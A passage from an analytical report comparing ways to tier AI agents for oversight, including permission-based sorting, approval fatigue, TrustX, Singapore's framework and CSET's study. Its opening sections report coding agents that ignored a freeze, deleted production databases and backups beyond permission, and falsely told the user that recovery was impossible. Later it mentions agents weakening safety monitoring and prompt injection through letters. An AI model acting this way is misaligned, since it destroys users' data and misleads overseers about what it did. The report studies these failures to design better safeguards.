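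During the freeze, the agent ran "npm run db:push", a command that programmers typically use to update a database's structure. The command wiped the live production database, which held records on 1,206 executives and about 1,200 companies. When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had acted without permission and had "panicked" because the database appeared empty.

The agent also wrongly reported that Lemkin couldn't recover the data because it had destroyed every version of the database. On July 19, Lemkin wrote that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, had worked. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide already said that a rollback reverses database changes. Lemkin later told Fortune (2025) that he should have challenged the agent's claim. According to heise, the app was only a demonstration, though it held real data, and Lemkin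 lost about 100 hours of work.

Most of these details come from Lemkin's posts and screenshots. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the most important one, that an agent working in development had deleted production data, and called it "unacceptable". Lemkin's first complaint was that the agent had ignored orders, while Replit's main remedy was to limit what the agent could access. At the time, Replit used one database for previews, testing and live data. In a later account, SaaStr accepted that this was the biggest problem and added that its team had never imagined the databases were the same.

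The agent's statements about panic are poor evidence of the cause, because a language model's account of its own behaviour may not describe what produced it. It had also just been wrong about something much easier to check.

Replit began separating development and production databases automatically. It also improved its restore function, gave the agent access to the company's documentation, and started work on a mode that lets users plan with the agent without risking changes. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent's sessions connect to the development database, and a published app uses a separate one. Production databases also have scheduled backups, and a user has to type "restore" before switching to one. Replit keeps the version that the backup replaces, but the user needs help from its support team to recover it.

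The separation protects live records even if the agent disobeys and the user isn't watching. The planning mode offers less protection. SaaStr notes that it still doesn't enforce a freeze, because the agent can change code again as soon as the user leaves that mode. On July 20, Lemkin had declared another freeze, and the agent broke it almost immediately.

### Purpose and permission

A reviewer who asked what Lemkin's agent could change would have put it in the action-taking tier, because it could erase the live database. Asking only about its purpose could have misled the reviewer, since building an app sounds like drafting, with a person to judge the result.

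The main argument for sorting by permission is that a mistake can affect anything the system can change, including things unrelated to its task. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a company that makes software for rental businesses. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage. The agent, which ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 inside the coding tool Cursor, had been working on a routine task in staging, a test copy of the system. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, the agent used a digital key whose broad permissions also covered the live system. The hosting company's interface allowed a single request to delete the data without confirmation, and the backups were stored in the same place as the data. A tier based on the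 staging task would have been low and would not have reflected the agent's ability to delete live data and backups.

Permissions are also easier to verify than purposes. A reviewer can list the passwords and keys an agent holds and test them, whereas a statement of purpose only records what someone hopes the agent will do. Amazon Web Services' *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* classifies systems by permissions. Its lowest category is for read-only systems, which can give information and recommendations but can't change anything unless a person explicitly acts.

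However, a system's permissions are a poor guide to the harm it can cause when people act on its output. Air Canada's chatbot and the Home Office's asylum summaries could not change a booking or refuse a claim, so both would presumably fall in the lowest category of AWS's matrix. An organisation that sorted only by permission would give them the least attention.

Sorting by permissions can also overstate the danger. Almost any coding agent that can run commands could in principle do damage, and putting them all in the top tier doesn't help anyone decide which to check first. The best solution is to limit each agent's permissions to what its purpose requires. If the insurer removes the database password from its programmer's computer, the agent can still repair the claims software, and it can fairly move to a lower tier. Sorting by purpose gives the programmer no such reason to remove the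 password.

An agent can use a legitimate permission in a way that nobody wanted. For example, an agent with permission to delete old files may delete the wrong ones. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They recommend that tools distinguish what an agent may do from what the user intended. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had read routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring (ABC News, 2026).

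### How closely people supervise agents

The best public data on supervision come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and the coding agent Claude Code. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined about a million tool calls, each a single use of a tool by a customer's agent. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, and 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible.

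These figures are reassuring, but they don't show whether anyone was involved in the roughly 8,000 irreversible actions in the sample. If people were involved in 73% of those too, about 2,200 had no human involvement. The number would be higher if irreversible actions were concentrated in complex work, where the share with human involvement was 67%, compared with 87% for the simplest tasks. Anthropic also relied on Claude to classify the actions, without data on whether customers reviewed them later or whether some were only simulations.

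Anthropic could follow whole sessions of Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with fully automatic approval about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions this rose to more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent before it stops.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but do so by watching for trouble as it works rather than approving each action beforehand.

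That is plausible, but interruptions are weak evidence of vigilance. A user who approves every action can refuse a bad one without interrupting, so interruptions would probably rise after a switch to automatic approval even if the user paid no more attention. Most interruptions also weren't obviously about danger. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow or doing too much (17%).

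Live supervision also depends on timing. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so a person would have had to notice, understand and stop the command almost at once. At the other extreme, by early January 2026 about one turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes, and few people would watch a screen attentively for that long.

### Why people stop reading approval prompts

By default, Claude Code needs the user's approval to run a command or change a file. Users approve 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic says the repeated requests cause approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

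The 93% acceptance rate doesn't prove fatigue by itself, because a careful user would also accept most requests if most were harmless. It also doesn't show the share of harmful requests that users catch, because the 7% they refuse could include all of the harmful ones or none.

Still, a high acceptance rate can lead to fatigue. Suppose an agent asks for approval 500 times in a week and only one request would do serious damage. A programmer who spends 15 seconds on each will take about two hours to prevent one mistake, and will find almost every time that reading the request was unnecessary. A programmer who faces hundreds of prompts mostly wants to get back to work, whereas the reviewers in experiments on wrong AI advice had a question to answer each time.

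Approval prompts often don't help. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of them, and uninformative prompts to 31. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. A prompt that showed Lemkin only "npm run db:push" might not have stopped the deletion either, since the command doesn't mention live records. The reports aren't enough to estimate how risky automatic approval is, because nobody knows how many sessions used it without trouble.

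Many tools offer an "always allow" button to reduce approval prompts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) warns that this silently widens what the system treats as trusted. Salerno and colleagues add that repeated approvals may reflect tiredness more than a settled preference, so a tool shouldn't treat them as consent to similar actions in future.

Developers who carefully review a coding agent's code aren't much more careful when approving its actions. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference that chance could easily explain. Code review can't make up for this, because a command that deletes a database may leave no trace in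 the finished code. Only 20% of the developers said they logged or audited what their agents did.

Knowing about the risks doesn't seem to make developers much more careful either. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which they needed to do because heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more requests. The answers were self-reported and the sample wasn't representative, so the exact percentages are less important than the lack of any sign that developers who know about the risks review actions more closely.

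Developers review some actions more closely than others. While 21% often approved reading secrets and other sensitive files without close review, 36% did so for using the internet or outside services. Asked when an agent should stop and check, 65% chose changes to critical, production or security-sensitive code.

### A level of oversight for each kind of action

An organisation can build the same distinctions into its rules by assigning a tier to each kind of action an agent takes, rather than to the whole application. The table shows how this might work for the insurer's coding agent.

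| Kind of action | Example | Result of a mistake | Possible oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Search the claims software for a bug | Nothing changes, but private data may leak | No approval, with passwords and customer files off limits |
| Reversible write | Edit code in the project folder | A programmer restores the previous version | After-the-fact review |
| Irreversible write | Delete live claims records | The insurer may lose the records for good | No permission at all, or prior approval |
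| External message | Email a customer about an outage | Nobody can recall the email | Prior approval |
| Payment | Buy more server capacity | The money may be hard to get back | A spending cap, with prior approval above it |

Claude Code's automatic mode already distinguishes between some kinds of actions. It allows read-only actions and edits inside the project folder, where programmers can review and undo changes, and screens most other actions before they run.

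*The Security Autonomy Matrix* (Zeltser, 2026) applies a similar idea to cybersecurity agents. Each row covers one workflow and records how independently the agent may read, write, send, spend and delete. For each of these actions, the organisation chooses one of five levels of autonomy, from a person doing everything to the agent acting alone with audits afterwards. The row also records who is accountable, where a person can approve or reverse an action, what harm remains possible, and what will cause the organisation to reconsider its choices.

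Zeltser's example is an agent that removes phishing emails. It can read mailboxes on its own, but a person approves each deletion because the agent might permanently delete a genuine message. In a summary for SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, Zeltser suggests moving suspicious messages to a recoverable quarantine instead. An administrator can then restore a genuine message, so the agent can handle routine removals without approval. Like Replit's separate databases, the quarantine makes a mistake less harmful without requiring anyone to watch more closely.

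Every grant of autonomy in the matrix has an expiry date. The organisation can withdraw a grant earlier, for example if the agent removes two genuine messages in a quarter, and a significant change to the underlying model is a reason to reconsider it. Expiry dates are a good defence against autonomy creep, because the agent's permission lapses unless someone renews it. But renewal can become a formality, particularly if one manager has to renew dozens of grants on the same day.

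### Sorting coding tasks at a bank

*Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* (Kang, 2026) sorts coding tasks by what the finished code will affect. The scheme is for banks and other regulated companies, and it uses four criteria: whether the code affects a function that regulators want people to oversee, such as credit approval; how close the code is to customers; whether the company can reverse the change without harming customers; and how sensitive the data are.

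The answers lead to one of three levels of oversight. If an agent will change the threshold for approving loans, a person approves the plan before the agent writes code and the result before it goes live. If the agent will add a date filter to a mobile banking app, it writes and tests the code alone, and a person approves only the release. If the agent will change the bank's internal testing tools, it does everything, and software monitors the result.

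Kang estimates that a bank would keep about 91% of the speed of unsupervised agents. The estimate assumes that 70% of tasks get the lightest oversight and keep 98% of their speed, 20% get the middle level and keep 85%, and 10% get the strictest and keep 55%:

speed kept = 0.70 × 98% + 0.20 × 85% + 0.10 × 55% ≈ 91%

Less favourable assumptions give 84%, and more favourable ones give 97%. No bank has tested these numbers, and a bank with more tasks in the strictest group would keep less of the speed.

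The published rules also have gaps. Reversibility matters only for code that indirectly affects customers, so an irreversible internal change could get the lightest oversight. Uncertain cases are meant to go to the strictest level, but the check for uncertainty comes only after all directly customer-facing code has been assigned to the middle level. If it is unclear whether a change to a banking app affects credit approval, the change would therefore get the middle level instead of the strictest.

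Kang's scheme also would not have caught the problem at Replit, because it is used to assess the code an agent produces, and Replit's agent did the damage while still developing the app. An agent with a harmless task, such as adding a field to an internal log, can delete a live database if it has the right password. A bank that used the scheme would still need separate limits on what its agents can do while they work.

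### What finer sorting costs

Sorting by action takes more work than sorting by application. An organisation with 40 applications makes 40 decisions if it gives each one tier, 200 if it considers five kinds of action for each, and 400 if it also separates test systems from live ones. It can't easily skip separating them, because a command that is harmless in testing may be disastrous on live data.

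It can also be hard to tell which kind of action a tool performs. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had a language model label 100 tools from their names and descriptions. The model agreed with human reviewers on the main action for 90% of the tools, but on the complete set of actions for only 69%. The test deliberately included ambiguous tools, so the model would probably do better on a typical set. Even when the labels are correct, an agent can cause harm by combining permitted actions. For example, an agent allowed to read a customer's file and send emails could leak private data by doing one after the other.

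Yan also tested whether rules of this kind protect people, in an experiment with 113 participants who had no professional software background. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action individually, and another relied on a model to review the actions. A third set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

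The people with standing rules did worst, letting through 148 of the unrequested actions, about 60% of those they faced, compared with about 40% for people who approved each action. The rules cut the number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but the total time was not reliably lower once Yan included the time spent setting them.

The main reason seems to be that participants rarely made decisions in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they had to make most decisions later, and they personally approved 133 of the 148 actions. This doesn't explain why they approved more than people without rules, and the experiment can't isolate the cause because it compared whole designs. A company's security team might also set firmer rules than members of the public do. But if a company requires human approval for nearly all of its agents' actions, it will still depend on people who may be tired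 of prompts, even if it has sorted those actions carefully.

A fair argument for giving a whole application one tier is that a single label is easier to manage. Staff can remember it, auditors can compare it across departments, and a buyer can assign it before knowing every command the software will use. If nobody updates a detailed matrix, it could be worse than a rough tier that people follow.

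An organisation can set each application's tier by the most serious action its permissions allow, then sort individual actions only for applications that could do something damaging or hard to undo. Zeltser limits the matrix to such workflows. If eight of the 40 applications qualify, the organisation makes 40 additional decisions about kinds of action instead of 200. Some of the eight may not need the dangerous permission. Replit's agent can build an app without access to live records, which removes the need for anyone to review prompts about deleting them.

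## A company scoring scheme for AI agents

An agent can do harm by deleting records or spending money, but it may also pose risks because it can read confidential files, remember what a customer told it months ago, or direct other agents. A company that wants to account for all these risks has to combine several ratings into one tier, and how it combines them can affect the tier more than the ratings do.

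In July 2026, the Responsible AI Institute, a non-profit, published a scheme for agents that organisations build themselves. The scheme, set out in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026), scores an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions and converts the scores into low, medium or high risk. According to the institute's *TrustX for Finance*, U.S. Bank and NatWest are founding members of a working group on agents that can take actions such as initiating payments, and the scheme is one of the group's tools.

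### From twelve scores to three tiers

The table shows what earns the lowest and highest score on each dimension. The last two columns give Liu and colleagues' scores for a typical decision-support system, which advises, and a typical transaction agent, which makes purchases and payments.

| Dimension | Score of 1 | Score of 3 | Adviser | Transaction agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | No real-time oversight | 1 | 2 |
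| Decision scope | One specific task | The whole enterprise | 2 | 1 |
| Temporal coupling | Isolated actions | Continuous feedback loops | 1 | 1 |
| Action authority | Read-only or advisory | Full authority to execute transactions | 1 | 1 |
| System reach | One internal system | Third-party or cross-domain systems | 1 | 1 |
| Blast radius | One user or a small group | Enterprise-wide or public-facing | 2 | 1 |
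| Persistence | No memory | Long-term memory | 1 | 2 |
| Reversibility | Fully reversible | Irreversible or cascading | 1 | 1 |
| Control authority | Works alone | Directs fleets of agents | 1 | 1 |
| Data sensitivity | Public data | Regulated or most valuable data | 3 | 2 |
| Aggregation risk | Doesn't combine data | Combines data across sessions or infers new facts | 2 | 1 |
| Data egress | Constrained outputs | Several tools or external paths | 1 | 1 |
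| Total | | | 17 | 15 |

The assessor also picks one of five autonomy levels. At level 1, the user directs every action. At level 2, the user and the agent plan and act together. At level 3, the agent leads but consults the user, and at level 4 it asks for approval only in specified risky situations. At level 5, the user can only watch.

Three rules then set the tier:

- Tier 1 (low risk): every dimension scores 1 and the average is below 1.5.
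- Tier 2 (medium risk): the highest score is 2, or the average is at least 1.5. Autonomy level 3 or 4 also lifts a borderline case from low to medium.
- Tier 3 (high risk): any dimension scores 3, or the autonomy level is 5.

The controls become stricter with each tier. Tier 1 calls for documentation, audit logs and basic human oversight. Tier 2 adds measures such as limits on the model's behaviour, a kill switch and closer monitoring. Tier 3 can require outside validation, continuous monitoring, reports to regulators and board approval. A separate checklist, covering topics such as personal data and credit decisions, affects which controls the company should consider but doesn't change the tier.

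The average in the rules can never change the tier. To average 1.5, an agent needs at least one score of 2 or 3, and that score already puts it in tier 2 or 3. Under the published rules, the highest score alone separates low from medium risk, although Liu and colleagues say that averaging helps.

Tier 1 is also very hard to reach. Of the 531,441 (3^12) possible sets of twelve scores, only one gives tier 1, while 4,095 give tier 2 and the other 99% give tier 3. Real agents aren't spread evenly over these combinations, but ordinary ones still miss tier 1. For example, a chatbot that remembers the user's previous question has session-based memory, which scores 2 instead of the required 1.

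Coding tools are an example of this problem. Under the scheme, a tool that only suggests code as a programmer types should be in tier 1. But the worked example puts the same kind of tool in tier 2, because it keeps context during a session and may see confidential code.

### An adviser ranked above an agent that pays

Liu and colleagues score seven types of agent to illustrate the scheme. Their totals and averages are all correct.

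| Type of agent | Autonomy level | Total | Average | Dimensions scoring 3 | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous agent | 5 | 28 | 2.33 | 4 | 3 |
| Tool-using agent | 3 | 25 | 2.08 | 2 | 3 |
| Physical agent, such as a self-driving car | 5 | 23 | 1.92 | 4 | 3 |
| Decision-support system | 1–2 | 17 | 1.42 | 1 | 3 |
| Transaction agent | 3 | 15 | 1.25 | 0 | 2 |
| Knowledge assistant | 1–2 | 14 | 1.17 | 0 | 2 |
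| Code-suggestion tool | 1 | 14 | 1.17 | 0 | 2 |

The decision-support system ranks above the agent that handles payments, even though it only advises. It is in tier 3 solely because some systems of this type use regulated clinical or financial data. With ordinary internal data, its total would fall to 16, putting it in tier 2.

An adviser can be more dangerous than an agent that acts, but the order here depends on scores that don't fit the transaction agent's description. Liu and colleagues describe agents that autonomously execute payments, purchases and claims, taking account of the user's preferences. But they give the agent a 1 on action authority, the score for read-only or advisory systems. Changing that score to 3 would raise the agent's total to 17, the same as the adviser's, and move it to tier 3.

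Other scores look too low as well. The transaction agent gets a 2 for persistence, but it uses account history that it keeps across sessions, which sounds like long-term memory and therefore a 3. A version that served customers would be public-facing, which means a 3 for blast radius. Any one of these corrections would put the agent in tier 3.

The scores are only illustrative, and Liu and colleagues say tier 2 is arguably the lowest suitable tier for a transaction agent that deals with customers. An agent that only prepared payments for a person to send might deserve scores close to the published ones, but it would then be a decision-support system. Saxena, one of the scheme's creators, describes payment agents quite differently in *Agentic AI Governance Lessons from Financial Services*, writing of payment systems that had acquired "the action authority of a high-risk deployment". A bank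 that copied the illustrative scores could install a kill switch but skip the outside validation.

The knowledge assistant has a similar problem. The illustration gives it a 1 for blast radius, as if it served a single user or a small group, but one of the examples is an assistant that answers customers' questions. Under the written definitions, Air Canada's chatbot would be in tier 3 because it was public-facing. The Home Office's asylum summaries would probably be there too, because the interviews contain sensitive data. So the scheme could flag two informational tools that sorting by role or by permission would have placed in the lowest tier.

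It would flag them for indirect reasons, though, because no dimension measures how badly an error could hurt one person. Suppose a factory has an assistant that reads a public equipment manual and tells a technician which valve to close. It has no memory, changes nothing itself and serves one user at a time, so it could score 1 on every dimension and be placed in tier 1, even though a wrong answer could kill the technician.

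The scheme also doesn't score how often an agent is wrong or how many of its errors people catch. An agent gets the lowest autonomy score if a person must approve every action, whether or not that person reads what they approve. But a payment agent that scores 3 for action authority stays in tier 3 no matter how closely its owner says people supervise it.

### Letting the highest score decide

The rule that one high score decides the tier is much older than AI agents. In 2003, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) completed a standard for rating federal computer systems. According to Route Fifty's *NIST completes new security standard* (2003), a system gets a high rating if a breach of any of its information would have a high impact, even if the rest matters little.

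Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their version could discourage useful tools that have risky features. They give the example of ambient voice technology, which Britain's National Health Service introduced despite such features and which they say has greatly improved efficiency. They defend the strict approach mainly by arguing that no number of low-risk properties should offset a single high-risk one. They also argue that an early warning lets developers build in safeguards, and that products designed without regard to governance won't survive once the rules become binding.

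The argument about offsetting is strong. An agent that scores 3 for irreversible actions and 1 for everything else averages 1.17, the same as the code-suggestion tool. The physical agent would look only moderately risky if judged by its average of 1.92, although it acts in public and its mistakes can be impossible to undo. The argument about innovation is weaker, because Liu and colleagues offer no evidence that stricter tiers lead to better products.

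NIST's use of the rule is also easier to justify. Federal agencies rate how much harm would follow if information leaked, if someone altered it, or if it became unavailable, so the highest rating describes the worst harm. Several TrustX dimensions instead describe features that might lead to harm. Long-term memory gets a 3 even if the agent remembers only a manager's preferred meeting times. A company could avoid this problem by letting a single 3 decide the tier only for dimensions closely tied to harm, such as irreversible actions and regulated data.

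Relying on the highest score also magnifies mistakes by the assessor. Suppose an agent deserves a 2 on every dimension, and the assessor has a 5% chance of wrongly giving it a 3 on each. If these mistakes are independent:

chance of landing in tier 3 by mistake = 1 − 0.95^12 ≈ 46%

Each such mistake would raise the average by only 0.08. Liu and colleagues list subjective scoring as a main limitation and accept that different users may get different results despite the detailed definitions.

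They also warn that a classification may not capture later changes in an agent. Saxena describes this autonomy creep in banking, where payment systems that began by flagging anomalies gradually gained the power to act, and no one revisited the original approval. To prevent this, the Responsible AI Institute's *Why Is Agent Risk Classification So Important?* recommends deciding beforehand which changes in an agent's capabilities will trigger a new classification.

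Reclassifying a system may not change its tier, however, because the tier can't rise above 3. A decision-support system that is already in tier 3 because of its data will stay there when it starts to make payments. A company that kept only the tier would see no difference, so it should also keep the twelve separate scores, which would show action authority rising from 1 to 3.

An agent's tier can also fail to reflect limits on what the agent is allowed to do. If an insurer lowers its payment assistant's cap from $50,000 to $1,000, the most it could lose in a single payment falls by the same proportion. But the assistant stays in tier 3 because it can still execute transactions, so the tier system gives the insurer no incentive to lower the cap.

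### Singapore's limits on tools and autonomy

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) puts more emphasis on such limits and doesn't use a points score. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, published the first version in January 2026. The framework separates an agent's action-space (what its tools and permissions allow it to do) from its autonomy (how far it can decide for itself how to reach a goal). An agent that can read any file to diagnose a fault but can't change any has a small action-space and considerable autonomy, while one that can edit files but needs approval at each step has a larger action-space and less autonomy.

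Organisations then judge the impact and likelihood of a failure. Impact depends on how much error the setting can tolerate, whether the agent can reach sensitive data or external systems, what it can change, and whether anyone can reverse the change. Likelihood depends on the agent's autonomy, the complexity of the task and its exposure to outside systems. An organisation that asks about tolerance for error would catch the factory assistant, which it could miss using the twelve TrustX scores.

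IMDA uses financial transactions, which the transaction agent handles, as its example of work that requires a high degree of accuracy, in contrast with summarising internal meetings. It also lists payments among the irreversible actions for which organisations should consider requiring a person's approval. But it describes several acceptable degrees of supervision, including one in which a person approves only payments above a set amount. The framework would therefore allow an insurer either to require approval for every payment or to let its assistant pay small claims without approval.

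That flexibility suits companies that know their own risks, but it makes their decisions hard to compare. Two insurers could follow the framework in good faith and supervise identical agents differently. With TrustX, they would at least have to explain why one of them had chosen a different score.

An updated version from May 2026 includes a real transaction agent. Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. According to IMDA, the human resources director first issues a digital authorisation for each month's run. It specifies which employee records the agent may use, limits on expense claims, and a ceiling on the total bank transfer. Salaries and bank details stay in a secure part of the hardware that the agent can't read, and the hardware blocks any action outside the authorisation.

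These limits would catch an attempt to transfer ten times the payroll even if nobody were watching. They wouldn't catch an error within the ceiling, such as overpaying one employee and underpaying another. TrustX would probably score the agent low on data sensitivity, because the agent never sees the sensitive data, but would still put it in tier 3 because it executes transactions.

Dayos, a business software company, went further and based the tier for each type of internal IT request partly on whether a person could realistically review each step. It also rated how bad a mistake would be and whether anyone could undo it. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a selection of them biweekly. For another 30%, it proposes a repair and an engineer approves it. It doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

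Dayos's highest tier therefore removes the agent instead of adding more supervision. But Dayos seems too confident about its lowest tier. According to IMDA, the company believes errors there cause no lasting damage because every action is reversible. If an impostor is granted a password reset, an administrator can reverse it but can't take back files the impostor has already copied.

The updated framework also suggests checking whether reviewers are paying attention, such as by tracking how often they override the agent and how quickly they respond. A reviewer who approves a $900 payment in two seconds probably hasn't read the claim. A low override rate is harder to interpret, as it would be under Canada's draft directive.

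Even a plain written description can classify the payment agent sensibly. Stanford's *Know Your Risks*, a guide for university staff, puts AI in its high-risk tier if it can do things that are hard or impossible to reverse, or if it uses tools in ways that affect administrative data. A payment agent clearly meets that description, and the guide separately requires a person to approve spending. The guide also lists medical diagnosis aids and student admissions screening as high-risk, so the highest tier includes systems that don't take actions themselves.

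### Multiplying impact by autonomy

A third approach combines the ratings in a formula that gives credit for supervision. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose it for financial institutions. They rate an agent's impact from 1 to 10 and its autonomy from 1 to 5, then add a score for its tools:

risk score = 0.6 × (impact × autonomy) + 0.4 × tool score

Impact is supposed to measure the greatest harm a wrong output could do, but its reference points describe the agent's role. An agent scores 1 for retrieving information, 5 for making recommendations to a person with real authority, and 10 for having direct write access to a trading or credit system without human confirmation. These roles are in effect the informational, decision-support and action-taking tiers.

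Each tool adds between 0.5 points, for reading internal data, and 5 points, for irreversible actions such as bank transfers. The tool score can't exceed 20, so the highest possible risk score is 38. An agent is in the highest tier from 28.5 points and in the lowest below 15.2. (Narayanan and Nagaraj call their highest tier 1 and their lowest tier 3, the reverse of TrustX.)

Suppose a payment agent has an impact of 10 and a single tool, which sends money. Its tier then depends on how people supervise it.

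| Supervision | Autonomy | Risk score | Tier by the formula | Tier under TrustX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments go out after a delay unless someone intervenes | 2 | 14 | Lowest | Highest |
| A person reviews a log of payments every day | 3 | 20 | Middle | Highest |
| A person sees only the exceptions | 4 | 26 | Middle | Highest |
| Nobody reviews individual payments | 5 | 32 | Highest | Highest |

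The first row is the most worrying result. The agent can send money irreversibly, and the payment goes out even if the person who is supposed to intervene is away. Yet the scheme puts it in the lowest tier, where the institution only has to check the pattern of its outputs before launch. Agents in the highest tier also have to pass tests against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. A payment agent that reads claimants' letters needs that test, because a letter could contain an instruction to pay a different account.

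Giving credit for supervision is reasonable if the supervision works. Lowering autonomy from 5 to 2 cuts the product of impact and autonomy by 60%. If that product measured expected harm, this cut would imply that a person with a chance to intervene prevents 60% of the harm. The benefits caseworkers in Los Angeles corrected only 18.5% of a chatbot's wrong suggestions, even though they had to answer every question.

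The formula also gives little weight to the possibility that advice can be dangerous. With an impact of 5, a recommendation tool can score at most 23, so it can never reach the highest tier. A tool that only retrieves information can score at most 11 and always stays in the lowest tier. The business that owns the agent assigns the impact score, and a senior risk officer countersigns it. They could assign more than 5 to a tool that gives dangerous advice, but the reference points don't encourage this.

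According to IMDA, the private bank of OCBC in Singapore uses agents to draft memos on the sources of customers' wealth from documents such as tax filings, and people check the drafts and make every decision. The formula would put these agents in the lowest tier, with at most 11 points if a person approves each step. TrustX would probably put them in the highest tier because of the financial data. The two schemes thus disagree by two tiers about both the adviser and the closely supervised payer.

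Adding tools can by itself move an agent to a higher tier if its score is near a boundary, although Narayanan and Nagaraj say they prove that this can never happen. If the payment agent with 14 points gains access to seven internal dashboards, its score rises to 15.4 and it moves to the middle tier, even though the dashboards don't let it send any more money. The cap does stop an agent with 60 read-only tools and little impact from reaching a higher tier.

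The system records which agents rely on the output of others. If an agent fails its tests, the system automatically blocks every agent further down the chain, regardless of tier. In a simulation with 17 agents, one failure blocked six others and left ten running. A payment agent in the lowest tier that relies on another agent to check claims would therefore stop if the checking agent failed a test. It would keep paying if the checking agent passed its tests but misread a particular claim.

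A minimum tier would fix the worst result more directly. An institution could put any agent that can make irreversible payments in at least the middle tier, whatever its score, and require a prompt-injection test for it. The payment agent with 14 points would then need that test even if its owner promised that someone would monitor it.

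## An experiment on whether people sort AI systems alike

Two reviewers can put the same AI system in different tiers even when they use the same scheme. TrustX's scores are subjective, as its designers admit, and the three tiers also depend on judgement. If one of the insurer's offices classifies an assistant as informational and another classifies it as decision-support, customers will get different safeguards depending on which office classified it.

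The closest direct test comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). In late 2020, CSET had 361 people make 1,831 classifications of AI systems from descriptions a few sentences long. *Classifying AI Systems* (Aiken, 2021) compares how they did using each of four frameworks, which CSET had developed with the US Department of Homeland Security and the OECD.

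### Perception, decision and action

Three of the frameworks asked for two ratings: the system's autonomy, or how much it does without a person, and its impact, or how much harm it could do. These correspond roughly to role and stakes. The main difference was in the labels for autonomy. Framework A used high, medium, low and none, while Framework B used significant, some and minimal. Framework C used perception, decision and action, which nearly match the three tiers. (Framework D asked nine questions, including the system's industry and the structure of its data.)

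| Framework C label | What the system does by itself | What a person does | Nearest tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Processes input and flags information | Evaluates it, decides and acts | Informational |
| Decision | Also produces a decision, prediction or recommendation | Takes the action | Decision-support |
| Action | Also carries out the action | Only set-up and routine maintenance | Action-taking |

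Framework C doesn't match the three-tier scheme exactly. Software that flags doubtful applications for benefits would probably count as perception in Framework C, but it is decision support in the three-tier scheme because flagging an application in effect recommends a closer look.

All three frameworks rated impact as high, medium or low. In Framework C, high impact meant a possible death or a serious risk to national security, civil rights or the organisation's work. Medium impact meant a risk that someone could mitigate, such as a risk to a person's livelihood, and low impact meant little or no risk.

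### More agreement on stakes than on role

CSET called a rating consistent if at least 65% of people chose the same level, and accurate if at least 65% chose the level experts had assigned. With Framework C, people rated eight systems on autonomy and impact, which makes 16 ratings. Seven of these (44%) were both consistent and accurate, more than with Framework A or B. Five of the eight systems received a consistent impact level, but only two a consistent autonomy level.

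Individuals showed the same pattern, matching the experts on an average of 73% of their impact ratings and 48% of their autonomy ratings. Random guessing among the three labels would match about 33%. If the insurer's staff did no better, they would misjudge the role of about 21 of its 40 applications.

Even a consistent rating leaves a lot of room for disagreement. If a, b and c are the shares of people who choose each level, then:

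chance that two people agree = a² + b² + c²

Suppose 65% of people choose one level and the rest split evenly between the other two. The chance that two randomly chosen people agree is then 0.65² + 0.175² + 0.175², or about 48%. A rating could therefore pass CSET's test even though two people would disagree more often than not. This matters because many organisations have only one person sort each application.

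The result also weakens the main practical argument for sorting by role, that a reviewer can identify the role from a one-page proposal. CSET's participants had short descriptions and found impact easier to judge than role.

Participants agreed about a system's autonomy mainly when it was highly autonomous, as with Aegis, which detects incoming missiles and fires interceptors at them. This suggests that much of the disagreement was about less autonomous systems, where people have to distinguish informing from recommending. Legal duties often depend on that distinction.

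The labels can overlap. For example, one system scans satellite images for icebergs, determines each object's type, position and size, and enters the result in a marine safety database that officials consult. A reviewer could reasonably choose perception because officials evaluate the information, decision because the software identifies the object, or action because it updates the database by itself.

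When Aiken lowered the threshold for consistency from 65% to a simple majority, the number of consistent autonomy ratings under Framework C more than doubled, to at least five of eight. So a majority often agreed on a rating, but a large minority disagreed.

### Better labels and a summary table

CSET concludes that people judged autonomy better with descriptive labels than with "high", "medium" and "low". They did better with Framework C than with Framework A, but the labels may not be the only reason. Framework A also had a fourth level and longer definitions, and CSET tested it with different people and a larger set of systems.

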